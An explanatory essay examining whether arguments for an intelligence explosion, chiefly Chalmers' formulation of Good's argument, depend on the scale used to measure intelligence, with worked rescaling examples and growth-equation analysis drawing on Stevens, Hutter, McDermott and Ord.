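# Does the case for an intelligence explosion depend on how intelligence is measured?

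## What is the argument for an intelligence explosion, and where does it use a measure?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence in which AI systems design more intelligent AI systems, which in turn design still more intelligent ones, until machines are far more intelligent than any human. Many writers call this the singularity, though that word also has looser meanings. The argument for expecting an intelligence explosion is short and relies on claims that one system is more intelligent than another, more intelligent by a certain amount, or far more intelligent. All of these claims presuppose a way to compare minds, but some presuppose much more than others.

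The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its original form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, because ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, on principles that Good declined to guess at.

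The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, begins with three definitions. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

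1. AI will exist before long, unless a defeater intervenes.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again on that condition.

The conclusion is that, if no defeater intervenes, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a successful ban on the research. For premise 1, Chalmers argues that people will eventually be able to emulate a brain, and that they should be able to produce on purpose what evolution produced blindly. For premise 2, he relies on "extendible methods", which their users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, but programming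 and machine learning probably are.

Premise 3 contains Good's reasoning, which Chalmers spells out as a chain of systems. The first AI+ is AI₁, and its maker, human or machine, is AI₀. One system counts as significantly more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ (delta), the difference in intelligence between AI₀ and AI₁. Each later system (AI₂, AI₃, and so on) would be created by the one before it and be significantly more intelligent than its creator. Chalmers argues that each system will, absent defeaters, create the next, and that a long enough chain reaches AI++.

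Chalmers argues that each system can create the next by appealing to the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. AI₁ exceeds AI₀ in intelligence by δ, so the best system AI₁ can design exceeds the best AI₀ can design by at least δ. Since AI₀ was able to design AI₁, AI₁ can design a system that exceeds itself by at least δ. The same reasoning applies to its successor.

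Chalmers regards this thesis as the most crucial assumption in the argument and does not claim to have proved it. It could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because returns diminish, or because more intelligent systems are not always better designers. His argument requires it to hold only within some class of systems and for enough generations to reach superintelligence. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answers 26 commentaries on the paper, Chalmers said he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the thesis, since he thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on it.

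An intelligence explosion differs from a speed explosion, in which faster computers shorten the time needed to design still faster ones. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers treats the two kinds of explosion as logically independent and stipulates that a gain in speed alone does not count as a gain in intelligence. Speed is also straightforward to measure, because "twice as fast" means twice as many operations per second.

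"Twice as intelligent" has no such plain meaning, so Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that there is an intelligence measure, a rule that assigns a number to any system, with higher numbers for more intelligent systems. He grants that someone might deny that intelligence is a single property or that it can be compared across systems, and he later offers a version of the argument that does without the notion of intelligence. Good's version makes a similar assumption. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks Good's claim makes most sense if there is an unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies to machines. He grants this for the sake of argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), a paper that otherwise attacks the growth claims.

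### Order, differences and ratios

The assumption that every system has a number is weaker than it seems, because numbers on different scales carry different amounts of information. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual classification in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), sorting scales by which changes to the numbers leave their use intact.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers carries meaning. Race placings, for example, are the same whether the first three runners finished a tenth of a second apart or ten minutes apart. The organisers could replace 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 20 and 300, or any other numbers in the same order, and people could still tell who beat whom.

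On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30, and the two rises are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. Ratios are not meaningful, because they depend on where the scale puts its zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the standard example that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30. In Fahrenheit the same two readings are 140 and 86, and 140 is not twice 86.

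A ratio scale has a zero that is not set by convention, so ratios are meaningful too. The only change it allows is a change of unit, which leaves ratios the same. Length is measured on a ratio scale, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank whether we measure in metres, feet or inches.

Statisticians have disputed this scheme since Stevens proposed it, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to its use in the design of statistical software. The distinction between order, distance and proportion holds despite these objections. Stevens listed intelligence among the things that psychologists assess on ordinal scales. He thought that the better tests try to approximate an interval scale, and that no one needs to define zero intelligence.

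A rescaling replaces one measure with another that ranks all systems in the same order but gives them different numbers. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a mild rescaling, since equal differences stay equal. Taking logarithms is a more drastic one. If a measure gives three systems the values 10, 100 and 1,000, the gaps between them are 90 and 900. The base-10 logarithms are 1, 2 and 3, so the gaps are now equal, though the ranking is the same.

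### What each step needs

Premise 1 requires only a ranking if the "average human" is the median person, because changing the scores without changing their order leaves the same person at the median. The arithmetic mean depends on the distances between scores, but the argument doesn't require the mean.

AI+ also requires only a ranking, since it means a machine that ranks above every human in intelligence. Two children can likewise find out who is taller by standing back to back, without a ruler. An account of Chalmers' talk published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) includes the objection that telling AI apart from AI+ or AI++ requires a quantitative measure of intelligence. This objection has force for AI++ but not for AI+. Even a single ranking is a substantial assumption, though, because a machine far better than people at mathematics and far worse at judging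 character may have no definite place in it.

Premise 2 is almost as modest. It requires that each extension of the method yield a system that ranks above the last, and that enough extensions yield one that ranks above the most intelligent human. A machine that only just matches the average person needs more than one small improvement to get there. But the target is a position in a ranking, so we can tell when a machine has reached it without measuring how much the machine has improved.

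In its simplest form, even Good's recursive step needs only a ranking of machines by intelligence, without numbers. It assumes only that a more intelligent designer can always produce a more intelligent best design. AI₀ designed AI₁, so AI₀'s best design ranks at least as high as AI₁. AI₁ outranks AI₀, so AI₁'s best design outranks AI₀'s best design, and therefore outranks AI₁ itself. Repeating the step gives an endless sequence of increasingly intelligent machines.

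Such a sequence can level off, however, even though every machine in it is more intelligent than its maker. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a gain of 10% in one generation, 5% in the next, 2.5% in the next, and so on. Starting from 100, intelligence then rises to 110, 115.5 and about 118.4, but it never passes 122, so there is no explosion. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers' argument on the ground that a series of shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule such a series out, because every step must be at least as large as a fixed positive amount, δ.

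The answer is correct, and at this point the argument starts to need more than a ranking. Calling AI₇ significantly more intelligent than AI₆ requires comparing its lead with AI₁'s lead over AI₀, which is in a quite different part of the scale. An interval scale allows that comparison, but a ranking, such as the finishing order in a race, does not.

The proportionality thesis may also need a measure of intelligence with a true zero, since percentages require one and "proportionate" refers to percentages in the illustration of diminishing returns. IQ scores have no true zero. Testers chose 100 as the average by convention, so someone with an IQ of 110 is not 10% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100. Chalmers defines δ as a difference and, in his reply to the commentaries, states the thesis as the claim that an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence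 of the systems designed. But he also suggests taking δ as a ratio and setting AI++ at a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100 times, to block the objection that many steps of size δ might still not add up to AI++. He adds that the multiple must be large enough, on the measure in question, for the result to count as superintelligence.

This leaves the mouse. The definition of AI++ sets two distances side by side, from mouse to human and from human to machine, and requires the second to be at least as long as the first. A ranking gives no help, since it shows only that the mouse comes below the human and the human below the machine. Nor is it obvious what sort of distance Chalmers has in mind. Suppose that a measure gives the mouse 1 and the most intelligent human 100. If distance means difference, the human is 99 points ahead and AI++ begins at 199. If distance means ratio, the human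 has 100 times the intelligence of the mouse and AI++ begins at 10,000. The number of generations needed changes accordingly:

| Each generation adds | To reach 199 | To reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 generations | 990 generations |
| 10% | 8 generations | 49 generations |

Chalmers allows the chain to be limited, for example to 100 generations. Three of the four entries fall within that limit.

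Other descriptions of the end state require at least as much of a measure. Thorstad describes the hypothesis as being about machines "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human", which implies ratios of intelligence, and he cites Chalmers' comparison with a mouse as an example. The comparison can be read that way, but Chalmers' definition does not by itself require ratios. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe systems whose capabilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole, so they use a different point of comparison but still claim that the gap is large.

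Chalmers' reply to the economist Robin Hanson shows how much the argument depends on this word. Hanson had argued that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that a rise of three IQ points per decade comes to about 90 points in 300 years, which would take people to AI+ at best. He may well be right, but his reply depends on a judgement that 90 IQ points is a smaller difference than the one between a mouse and the most intelligent human, and no IQ test gives a score for a mouse.

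The argument needs only a ranking of systems to reach AI+, but the step from AI+ to AI++ depends on how far apart the ranked systems are. Two measures can rank systems in the same order but put different distances between them. Chalmers concedes that an argument that succeeds on one measure will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it. This leaves open whether any fact about the systems makes one measure right about the distances and the other wrong.

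## Can relabelling the scale make the argument fail?

Chalmers himself raises this objection to premise 3, the step from AI+ to AI++. He writes that if the argument succeeds on one intelligence measure, "there will almost certainly be a rescaled intelligence measure", perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Rescaling changes only the numbers, so the failure cannot come from any new fact about the machines.

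The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that people who agreed on a ranking of all AI systems would still have to decide which numbers to give them. This problem is separate from the familiar complaint that nobody agrees what intelligence is, and he thinks far fewer researchers have noticed it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a counterargument from Walsh that raises a version of the problem for growth over time: progress that looks exponential on one measure may look linear on a logarithmic scale. The sentence in Chalmers' paper is about something simpler, the gaps between each machine and the next, regardless of when they were built.

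Logarithmic scales are in ordinary use, so the objection is not just a trick. Ord gives the example of Elo ratings in chess. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, adjusted to match an older rating system. Strength is measured so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Players with strengths of 1, 10 and 100 are 9 and 90 units apart in strength, but each is 400 Elo points from the next. Both scales predict the same results.

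### The same machines on different scales

Suppose the most intelligent human scores 10 on some measure and builds a machine that scores 11. Each machine then builds another that scores 10% more than itself, so the scores run 10, 11, 12.1, 13.31 and so on. The argument might require a fixed difference, meaning that every machine scores at least 1 point more than its maker, as the first machine did. Or it might require a fixed ratio, meaning that every machine scores at least 1.1 times as much as its maker. These machines meet both requirements.

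The base-10 logarithms of these scores are 1, 1.041, 1.083 and 1.124. Each is about 0.041 above the last, so the chain still meets the fixed-difference requirement. But the percentage gains shrink: the first machine scores 4.1% higher than the human, the second 4.0% higher than the first, and the third 3.8% higher than the second. If every later step must match the ratio set by the first, the chain fails at the second machine.

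A slower chain, in which each machine adds 1 point, has the scores 10, 11, 12 and 13. It meets the fixed-difference requirement on the original scale. The logarithms of these scores are 1, 1.041, 1.079 and 1.114, and the gaps shrink from 0.041 to 0.038 to 0.035, so the chain fails that requirement too on the logarithmic scale.

| Chain | Requirement | Original scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
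| Each machine adds 10% | Fixed difference | Met | Met |
| Each machine adds 10% | Fixed ratio | Met | Fails |
| Each machine adds 1 point | Fixed difference | Met | Fails |
| Each machine adds 1 point | Fixed ratio | Fails | Fails |

A chain that fails a requirement can keep rising. On the logarithmic scale, the chain of 10% gains rises for ever and reaches 100 times the human score after 2,392 generations, compared with 49 on the original scale. The figures differ because "100 times human" refers to a different machine on each scale. On the original scale, it means a score of 1,000. On the logarithmic scale, where the human scores 1, it means a score of 100, which is equivalent to an original score of 1 followed by a hundred zeros. The chain reaches an original score of 1,000 at generation 49 whichever scale is used, but on the logarithmic scale that machine is only three times as intelligent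 as the human.

Other rescalings make the target impossible to reach. Take the scale I/(I + 10), where I is the original score. The human scores 10/20, or 0.5. A machine with an original score of 1,000 gets 0.99, and no machine gets 1, however high its original score. On this scale, nothing can be twice as intelligent as the human, let alone 100 times. The chain of 10% gains also fails the fixed-difference requirement, since the first step is 0.0238 and the next is 0.0237. No chain could sustain steps of 0.0238 for long, because only 20 of them fit between the human's score and 1.

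The comparison with a mouse, which defines AI++, is just as sensitive. If the mouse's original score is 1 and the human's is still 10, AI++ begins at 19 when the gap is measured by differences and at 100 when it is measured by ratios. The next table repeats the calculation on other scales and converts each answer back into original scores, so that the same number stands for the same system.

| Scale | Mouse | Human | AI++ by differences begins at an original score of | AI++ by ratios begins at an original score of |
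|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score, I | 1 | 10 | 19 | 100 |
| Logarithm of I | 0 | 1 | 100 | Undefined |
| I/(I + 10) | 0.09 | 0.5 | 100 | No system qualifies |
| I to the tenth power | 1 | 10 billion | 10.7 | 100 |

The ratio of the human's score to the mouse's is undefined on the logarithmic scale because the mouse scores zero there. On the bounded scale the human scores 5.5 times as high as the mouse, so a machine that exceeded the human by the same ratio would need a score of 2.75, which is above the scale's ceiling.

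The tenth-power scale has the opposite problem, because it makes the argument succeed too easily. The first machine's original score of 11 becomes about 25.9 billion, which is 15.9 billion points above the human's score. The human is less than 10 billion points above the mouse. If superintelligence is judged by differences in score, the first machine is therefore already superintelligent, even though it outdoes the best human by only 10% on the original scale. Chalmers mentions only the rescalings on which his argument fails, but rescalings like this one are at least as damaging, because they make its conclusion trivial.

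### Turning δ into a ratio

If δ is a ratio and AI++ is a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times, as Chalmers suggests, then enough steps must reach AI++, because repeated multiplication by any fixed number above 1 eventually passes 100.

If each machine is δ times as intelligent as its maker, reaching 100 times the starting intelligence takes log 100 / log δ generations, rounded up. That is 49 generations at 10% improvement per generation, 95 at 5%, and 463 at 1%. Reaching it within 100 generations requires each machine to improve on its maker by at least 4.7%.

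This repair closes the gap in the arithmetic by adding the assumption that the measure has a true zero. On an interval scale, which has no true zero, we could add 90 to every score without changing anything of substance. The human would then score 100 instead of 10, and "100 times human" would mean 10,000, which corresponds to an original score of 9,910 instead of 1,000.

Relabelling can change which machines count as AI++ even on a scale with a true zero. Squaring every score keeps zero at zero, and a chain of scores with a constant ratio still has a constant ratio, though a different one. But if AI++ means 100 times the human score, a machine that originally scored ten times as high as the human now qualifies. If we take square roots instead, a machine needs 10,000 times the human's original score. The mouse comparison, read as a ratio, avoids this problem because its threshold changes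 with the scale. If the human scores 10 times as high as the mouse, squaring turns that factor into 100, but it also squares the machine's lead over the human, so the same machines count as AI++. With a fixed multiple, the argument therefore depends mostly on Chalmers's added condition that the multiple be large enough to count as superintelligence, and no calculation can show whether a measure meets that condition.

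Multiplying a score by 1.1 adds a constant to its logarithm, so a fixed ratio on the original scale is a fixed difference on the logarithmic scale. We can therefore state the same argument using ratios on the original scale or differences on the logarithmic one. It fails only when someone changes the scale without changing the wording to match.

### When the gains shrink

In *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, McDermott (2012) objected that shrinking increases reach a limit, and Chalmers answered by pointing to the minimum step δ. McDermott could still deny that each machine can build the next, but his point about shrinking increases gives no reason to.

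McDermott's objection works only if the gains shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. On a logarithmic scale, the scores 10, 11, 12 and so on also rise by smaller and smaller amounts, but the logarithm still passes any given number if the score goes high enough.

How quickly gains shrink also depends on the scale. Suppose each machine doubles its maker's score, so the scores run 10, 20, 40, 80, 160. On the bounded scale I/(I + 10), the scores are 0.5, 0.667, 0.8, 0.889 and 0.941. The gains are 0.167, 0.133, 0.089 and 0.052, and each later gain is close to half the one before. The same series of machines can therefore produce McDermott's converging series on one scale and a runaway series on another.

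A limit is real if some possible system ranks above it, and harmless otherwise. On the bounded scale, the chain of doublings eventually overtakes every system that has a score, so its limit is harmless. In the example of diminishing returns, intelligence starts at 100 and never passes 122, but a system with a score of 200 may well be possible, and the chain never reaches it.

Some rescaling gives an endless chain a minimum step δ exactly when the chain eventually outranks every possible system. Suppose first that some possible system T outranks every machine in the chain. T has a score on every scale, since a measure assigns a number to any system. If each machine beat its maker by at least δ, the chain would pass T's score after finitely many generations, a contradiction. So no rescaling can give this chain a minimum step. Suppose instead that the chain eventually outranks every possible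 system. Then we can relabel the first machine 1, the next 2, the next 3, and so on, and fit all other systems in between or below, so that every step is equal.

Chalmers needs only a limited chain, which gives much less protection against relabelling. We can number the first hundred machines of any rising series from 1 to 100 and fit every more intelligent system into the numbers above 100. Each machine is then one full step ahead of its maker, even in the series that never passes 122. In that series, the hundredth machine is 99 steps beyond the first on the new scale, but on the original scale it is less than a quarter more intelligent than the system that started the series.

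McDermott also held that no method of building AI can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that extendible methods matter only for the step from AI to AI+, where a small extension is enough, and that he expects more intelligent systems to find new methods. He offers only a judgement of plausibility about how much intelligence is possible above the human level. McDermott had said it would be surprising if the least intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the most that is possible. Chalmers thinks it would be just as surprising if that minimum were close to the maximum, given how many kinds of computation there are and how few evolution has explored. This part of the dispute is about how much lies above humans in a ranking of intelligence, which relabelling the scale does not change.

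### An explosion made by relabelling

Relabelling can also create the appearance of an explosion. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, another commentary on Chalmers' paper, Marcus Hutter (2012) gives the example of a world that consists only of noughts and crosses. The meaning of intelligence in that world is beyond dispute, and there is a best way to play. Faster computers could not improve on that, so a speed explosion would not bring an intelligence explosion.

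Chess also has a best way to play, which is to search every line to the end of the game and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. No existing computer can do this, so chess programs can only get closer to it. Hutter gives perfect play an intelligence of 1 and supposes that the best program at time t, for t below 1, has intelligence t. On this scale, the programs approach 1 at a steady pace, without an explosion. He then measures the same programs by 1/(1 − I), where I is a program's intelligence on the first scale. A program at 0.9 now scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100, and one at 0.999 scores 1,000. The scores go to infinity as t approaches 1.

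Mathematicians would call this a singularity, but Hutter doubts that it comes with a real intelligence explosion. Defining AI++ as a fixed multiple of an intelligence score doesn't avoid the problem of relabelling. A program that plays at 0.5 scores 2 on the new scale, so a program 100 times as intelligent on that scale would score 200. That is a playing level of 0.995, which is less than twice as good on the old scale.

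Hutter prefers the original bounded scale because a program scoring t + 0.001 seems only slightly more intelligent than one scoring t, and perfect play seems 1,000 times as intelligent as play scoring 0.001, not infinitely more. He concedes that such arguments are not easy to make rigorous. He also suggests that in a society of agents all close to the upper limit, a tiny lead on that scale might decide which of them survives or holds power, as a split second decides a race. He calls the analogy weak, but if such leads did matter that much, a scale that stretches the top end would describe them better.

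A firmer reason to reject 1/(1 − I) for chess is that it divides by zero for a perfect player, where I = 1. An intelligence measure in the required sense must assign a number to every system being measured, so the formula qualifies only if perfect players are left out.

Ord describes the same illusion with a term from physics. In Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole, some quantities become infinite at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates, and that the one at the centre of the black hole did not. The first is called a coordinate singularity and the second an essential singularity. Ord's example of a coordinate singularity in AI is a system's average time between mistakes. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at some kind of task, this time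 becomes infinite, while the percentage of correct answers only reaches 100. For a system that does one task after another, the average number of tasks per mistake is 1/(1 − p), where p is the share it gets right. This is Hutter's formula, and in this setting it measures something useful to an engineer.

So the formula doesn't always distort a scale, and it can even undo an earlier distortion. Applied to the bounded scale I/(I + 10), it gives 1 + I/10, which is the original unbounded score with a new zero and a new unit. The algebra is the same in both cases, so whether the formula creates a false explosion or reveals a real one depends on which scale was right to begin with.

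### What relabelling leaves alone

All these examples change only how a series of machines is described. How strong the objection is therefore depends on what AI++ means. If it means any system far enough above the human on the scale in use, changing the scale changes which systems count, and the conclusion can go from false to true without anyone building a new machine. If AI++ means a fixed kind of system, changing the scale can't change whether the conclusion is true.

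Rescaling keeps all systems in the same order, so it cannot change whether the chain reaches the chosen kind of system. Let T be the least intelligent system of that kind, and let the kind include everything that ranks at least as high as T. The chain reaches this kind if some machine in it ranks at least as high as T. Rescaling can change the size of the steps towards T, and whether T scores twice as high as a human or a million times as high, but not which machines rank at or above T.

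In his reply to McDermott, Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. He thinks that faster and more numerous machines might get us to something like this even if their algorithms could hardly improve further. He describes the being without using an intelligence score, so relabelling the scale would not change whether such a being will exist. He does use a scale when he adds that the being would stand to us as we stand to a mouse, or at least to a dog, but a reader may doubt that comparison and still be alarmed by the being.

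With AI++ fixed in this way, the argument's failure on the logarithmic scale does little to undermine its conclusion, because an argument needs true premises in only one wording. If each machine scores at least 10% more than its maker on the original scale, and AI++ is any system that scores at least 1,000 on that scale, then, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist by generation 49. Applying the fixed-ratio requirement to the logarithmic scores instead produces a false premise, and so a bad argument for the same true conclusion.

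The objection still applies to an earlier step, which is showing that the premise is true on at least one suitable scale. In support of the proportionality thesis, Chalmers observes that fairly small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. Alan Turing designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. But on a scale that puts Turing far above the average person and an early computer barely above no machine at all, the same history is a case of diminishing returns. Chalmers relies on an intuitive sense of these distances, and he restricts the whole argument to measures that agree well enough with it.

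Relabelling the scale doesn't change dates either. If a machine of the chosen kind appears eight years after the first AI+, it does so on every scale, so the claim that such a machine will follow within decades doesn't require a measure of intelligence. But saying that progress sped up during those eight years does require a scale, because it means comparing how much the machines improved in the later years with how much they improved in the earlier ones.

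## Which claims about the speed of growth survive a change of scale?

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually describe how the pace of progress will change. One forecaster expects exponential progress, another expects it to accelerate, and a third draws a curve that runs to infinity by some date. To see which of these descriptions depend on the scale, we can start from a common equation for growth. Let A be the score of the best AI system on some intelligence measure, and let dA/dt be the rate at which that score rises. The equation is

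dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the overall pace. The returns exponent, r, sets how strongly a higher score speeds up further improvement. When the score doubles, the rate of improvement stays the same if r is 0, doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2. Economic models of research often reduce to this form, and Ord starts from it.

If r is 0, growth is linear, and the score rises by the same number of points every year. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and the score rises by the same percentage every year. If r is above 1, growth is super-exponential, meaning it eventually overtakes every exponential curve. In this equation such growth is also singular, meaning the score would exceed every finite value before some finite date T. The standard case is hyperbolic growth, such as 1/(T − t), which doubles each time the time left until T halves.

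The scores in the next table all start at 1, with k equal to 1 per year.

| Years | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 3.31 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 3.92 | 100 |
| 1.9 | 2.90 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 | No value |

The last column reaches infinity after one year, and the column for r = 1.5 does so after two. The speed explosion, in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before, is a case of r = 2. If the first doubling takes two years, the speeds are 1, 2, 4 and 8 after 0, 2, 3 and 3.5 years, which all lie on the curve 4/(4 − t).

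Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Modellers usually think the equation will stop fitting before T but may still describe much of the growth. It can also stop fitting early. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and got a singularity on 13 November 2026, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recall in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. Population growth slowed instead. Plotting the logarithm of population would not have removed the singularity, because the logarithm of the fitted curve goes to infinity on the same day.

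### Relative and absolute growth

Thorstad distinguishes two senses in which growth can accelerate. Relative growth is the percentage change, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 2 to 4. Absolute growth is the change in points, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 2 to 3. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, while hyperbolic growth accelerates in both.

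Thorstad thinks exponential growth is often too slow to count as an explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. A blog post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) makes the same point with a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially, but its owner never gets unimaginably rich.

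Intelligence scores may lack the agreed unit and agreed zero that make a bank balance's growth rate uncontroversial. Comparing absolute gains requires an interval scale, which has a fixed unit, and comparing percentages requires a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. Suppose a score doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. If we add 100 to every score, the series becomes 101, 102, 104 and 108, and the yearly growth rates are 1.0%, 2.0% and 3.8%. The absolute gains are unchanged, but the percentage growth rate, which was a constant 100%, now rises every year. It approaches 100% once the scores are much larger than 100, but a short record would not show that.

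Taking logarithms turns relative growth into absolute growth, so whether progress is accelerating depends on the scale we choose as well as on which of Thorstad's two meanings we use.

### The rule for a new scale

Suppose that B = g(A), where g is the rescaling. The derivative g'(A) is the number of points that B gains for each small extra point of A. The growth rate on the new scale is therefore

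dB/dt = g'(A) × dA/dt

Suppose A grows exponentially, so that dA/dt = kA, and let B be the natural logarithm of A. The derivative of B with respect to A is 1/A, so dB/dt = (1/A) × kA = k. B therefore grows linearly, which means the same growth can be exponential on one scale and linear on another. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which improve roughly linearly in Elo ratings and exponentially in their odds of winning. Conversely, if A grows linearly, then e^A grows exponentially.

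Hyperbolic growth behaves differently. The next table follows a score of 1/(T − t), with time in years, as T approaches.

| Time left before T | Score | Base-10 logarithm of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0 |
| 36.5 days | 10 | 1 |
| 3.65 days | 100 | 2 |
| 8.8 hours | 1,000 | 3 |
| 53 minutes | 10,000 | 4 |

The logarithm passes every finite number before T, just as the score does, although it grows slowly for most of the year and doesn't pass 6 until the last 32 seconds. Taking the logarithm changes the shape of the curve but leaves the vertical asymptote at the same date. In natural logarithms the growth equation becomes dB/dt = e^B, which no longer has the form kB^r. Ord lists this equation among those that lead to a singularity, and notes that its curve lags behind every hyperbola and catches up only at the last instant.

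The third case is a power of the original measure, B = A^p, where p is any positive number. The derivative is pA^(p−1), so dB/dt = pkA^(p−1+r). Since A = B^(1/p), this becomes

dB/dt = pkB^(1 + (r−1)/p)

The new returns exponent is 1 + (r − 1)/p. An exponent of 1.5 becomes 2 if we take square roots of the scores (p = 1/2) and 1.25 if we square them (p = 2). The exponent never crosses 1, because dividing r − 1 by a positive number can't change its sign, and an exponent of exactly 1 stays at 1.

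By choosing p, we can turn any exponent above 1 into any other exponent above 1, and any exponent below 1 into any other exponent below 1. An r of 1.5 therefore means little until we know the scale. If r is 0.5, taking square roots of the measure makes growth linear. Taking fourth roots makes the exponent −1, so each improvement slows the next, even though better systems improved faster on the original scale.

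An illustration from Li and colleagues shows what stays fixed. They take an exponent of 1.39 and a starting growth rate that, if it stayed constant, would double the score every 4.5 months. The score then reaches infinity after 16.65 months. They stress that the figures are not a forecast. Their example on three scales looks like this:

| Scale | Returns exponent | Doubling time at the starting rate | Date of the asymptote |
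|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of A | 1.78 | 9 months | 16.65 months |
| A | 1.39 | 4.5 months | 16.65 months |
| A squared | 1.195 | 2.25 months | 16.65 months |

On the square-root scale, growth starts slowly and feedback is strong, while on the squared scale, growth starts fast and feedback is weak. Someone who compared only the doubling times or only the exponents would think these were three different forecasts.

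### When the asymptote survives

Powers and logarithms are only some of the possible rescalings. Ord gives a more general test by replacing kA^r with any function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). If the score rises at the rate f(A), it takes a time dA/f(A) to gain the small amount dA. Adding up these times gives the time needed to climb from the starting score A₀ to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

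Growth is singular if this total is finite and f(A) is positive at every score from the starting score up. If f(A) = A² and the starting score is 1, the total is 1, which is the date in the last column of the first table. If f(A) = A, reaching a score of A' takes a time equal to the natural logarithm of A', which has no upper limit, so exponential growth never reaches infinity.

The integral also shows why the asymptote doesn't move. Each term dA/f(A) is a length of time. On another scale, the same stretch of progress covers a different number of points at a different speed, but it still takes the same number of days. The total therefore stays the same as long as growth without bound on either scale implies growth without bound on the other. Ord calls two such measures "similar". A measure and its logarithm are similar, as are a measure and its square.

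The bounded scale I/(I + 10) is not similar to I, and growth can be singular on I without being singular on the bounded scale. If machines score 1/(T − t) on I, their score goes to infinity as t approaches T, but their score on the bounded scale only approaches 1.

The two descriptions still have a fact in common. Every possible system has a finite score, so machines that exceed every finite score before T have outranked every possible system by then. This claim depends only on a ranking and a date, so it also holds on the bounded scale. It is also astonishing, which is a good reason to doubt that the equation holds all the way to T.

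Ord also considers the possibility that computational efficiency goes to infinity while a broader measure of intelligence stays finite. Then T would be the date by which the problems that efficiency can solve are effectively solved. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks with answers that a program can check, and he thinks performance might level off on tasks without such a check. The two measures differ by more than a change of scale, because the broader one can rank systems in a different order.

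### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, all super-exponential growth is singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation by considering

dA/dt = A log A

The right-hand side grows faster than A, so growth is super-exponential. More specifically, it is doubly exponential, meaning that the logarithm of the score grows exponentially. But there is no singularity, because the time needed to reach a score of A' depends on log log A', which rises without limit. With a suitable constant in front, the equation gives the first column of scores below.

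| Year | Score | Base-10 logarithm | Base-2 logarithm of that logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 100 million | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 10 million billion | 16 | 4 |

These are the same machines on three scales, and their growth is doubly exponential, exponential and linear respectively. As Ord points out, growth can therefore be super-exponential on a measure but not on its logarithm. He gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, the score would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which eventually overtakes every exponential. Its logarithm, 0.05t², is quadratic, so every growing exponential eventually overtakes it.

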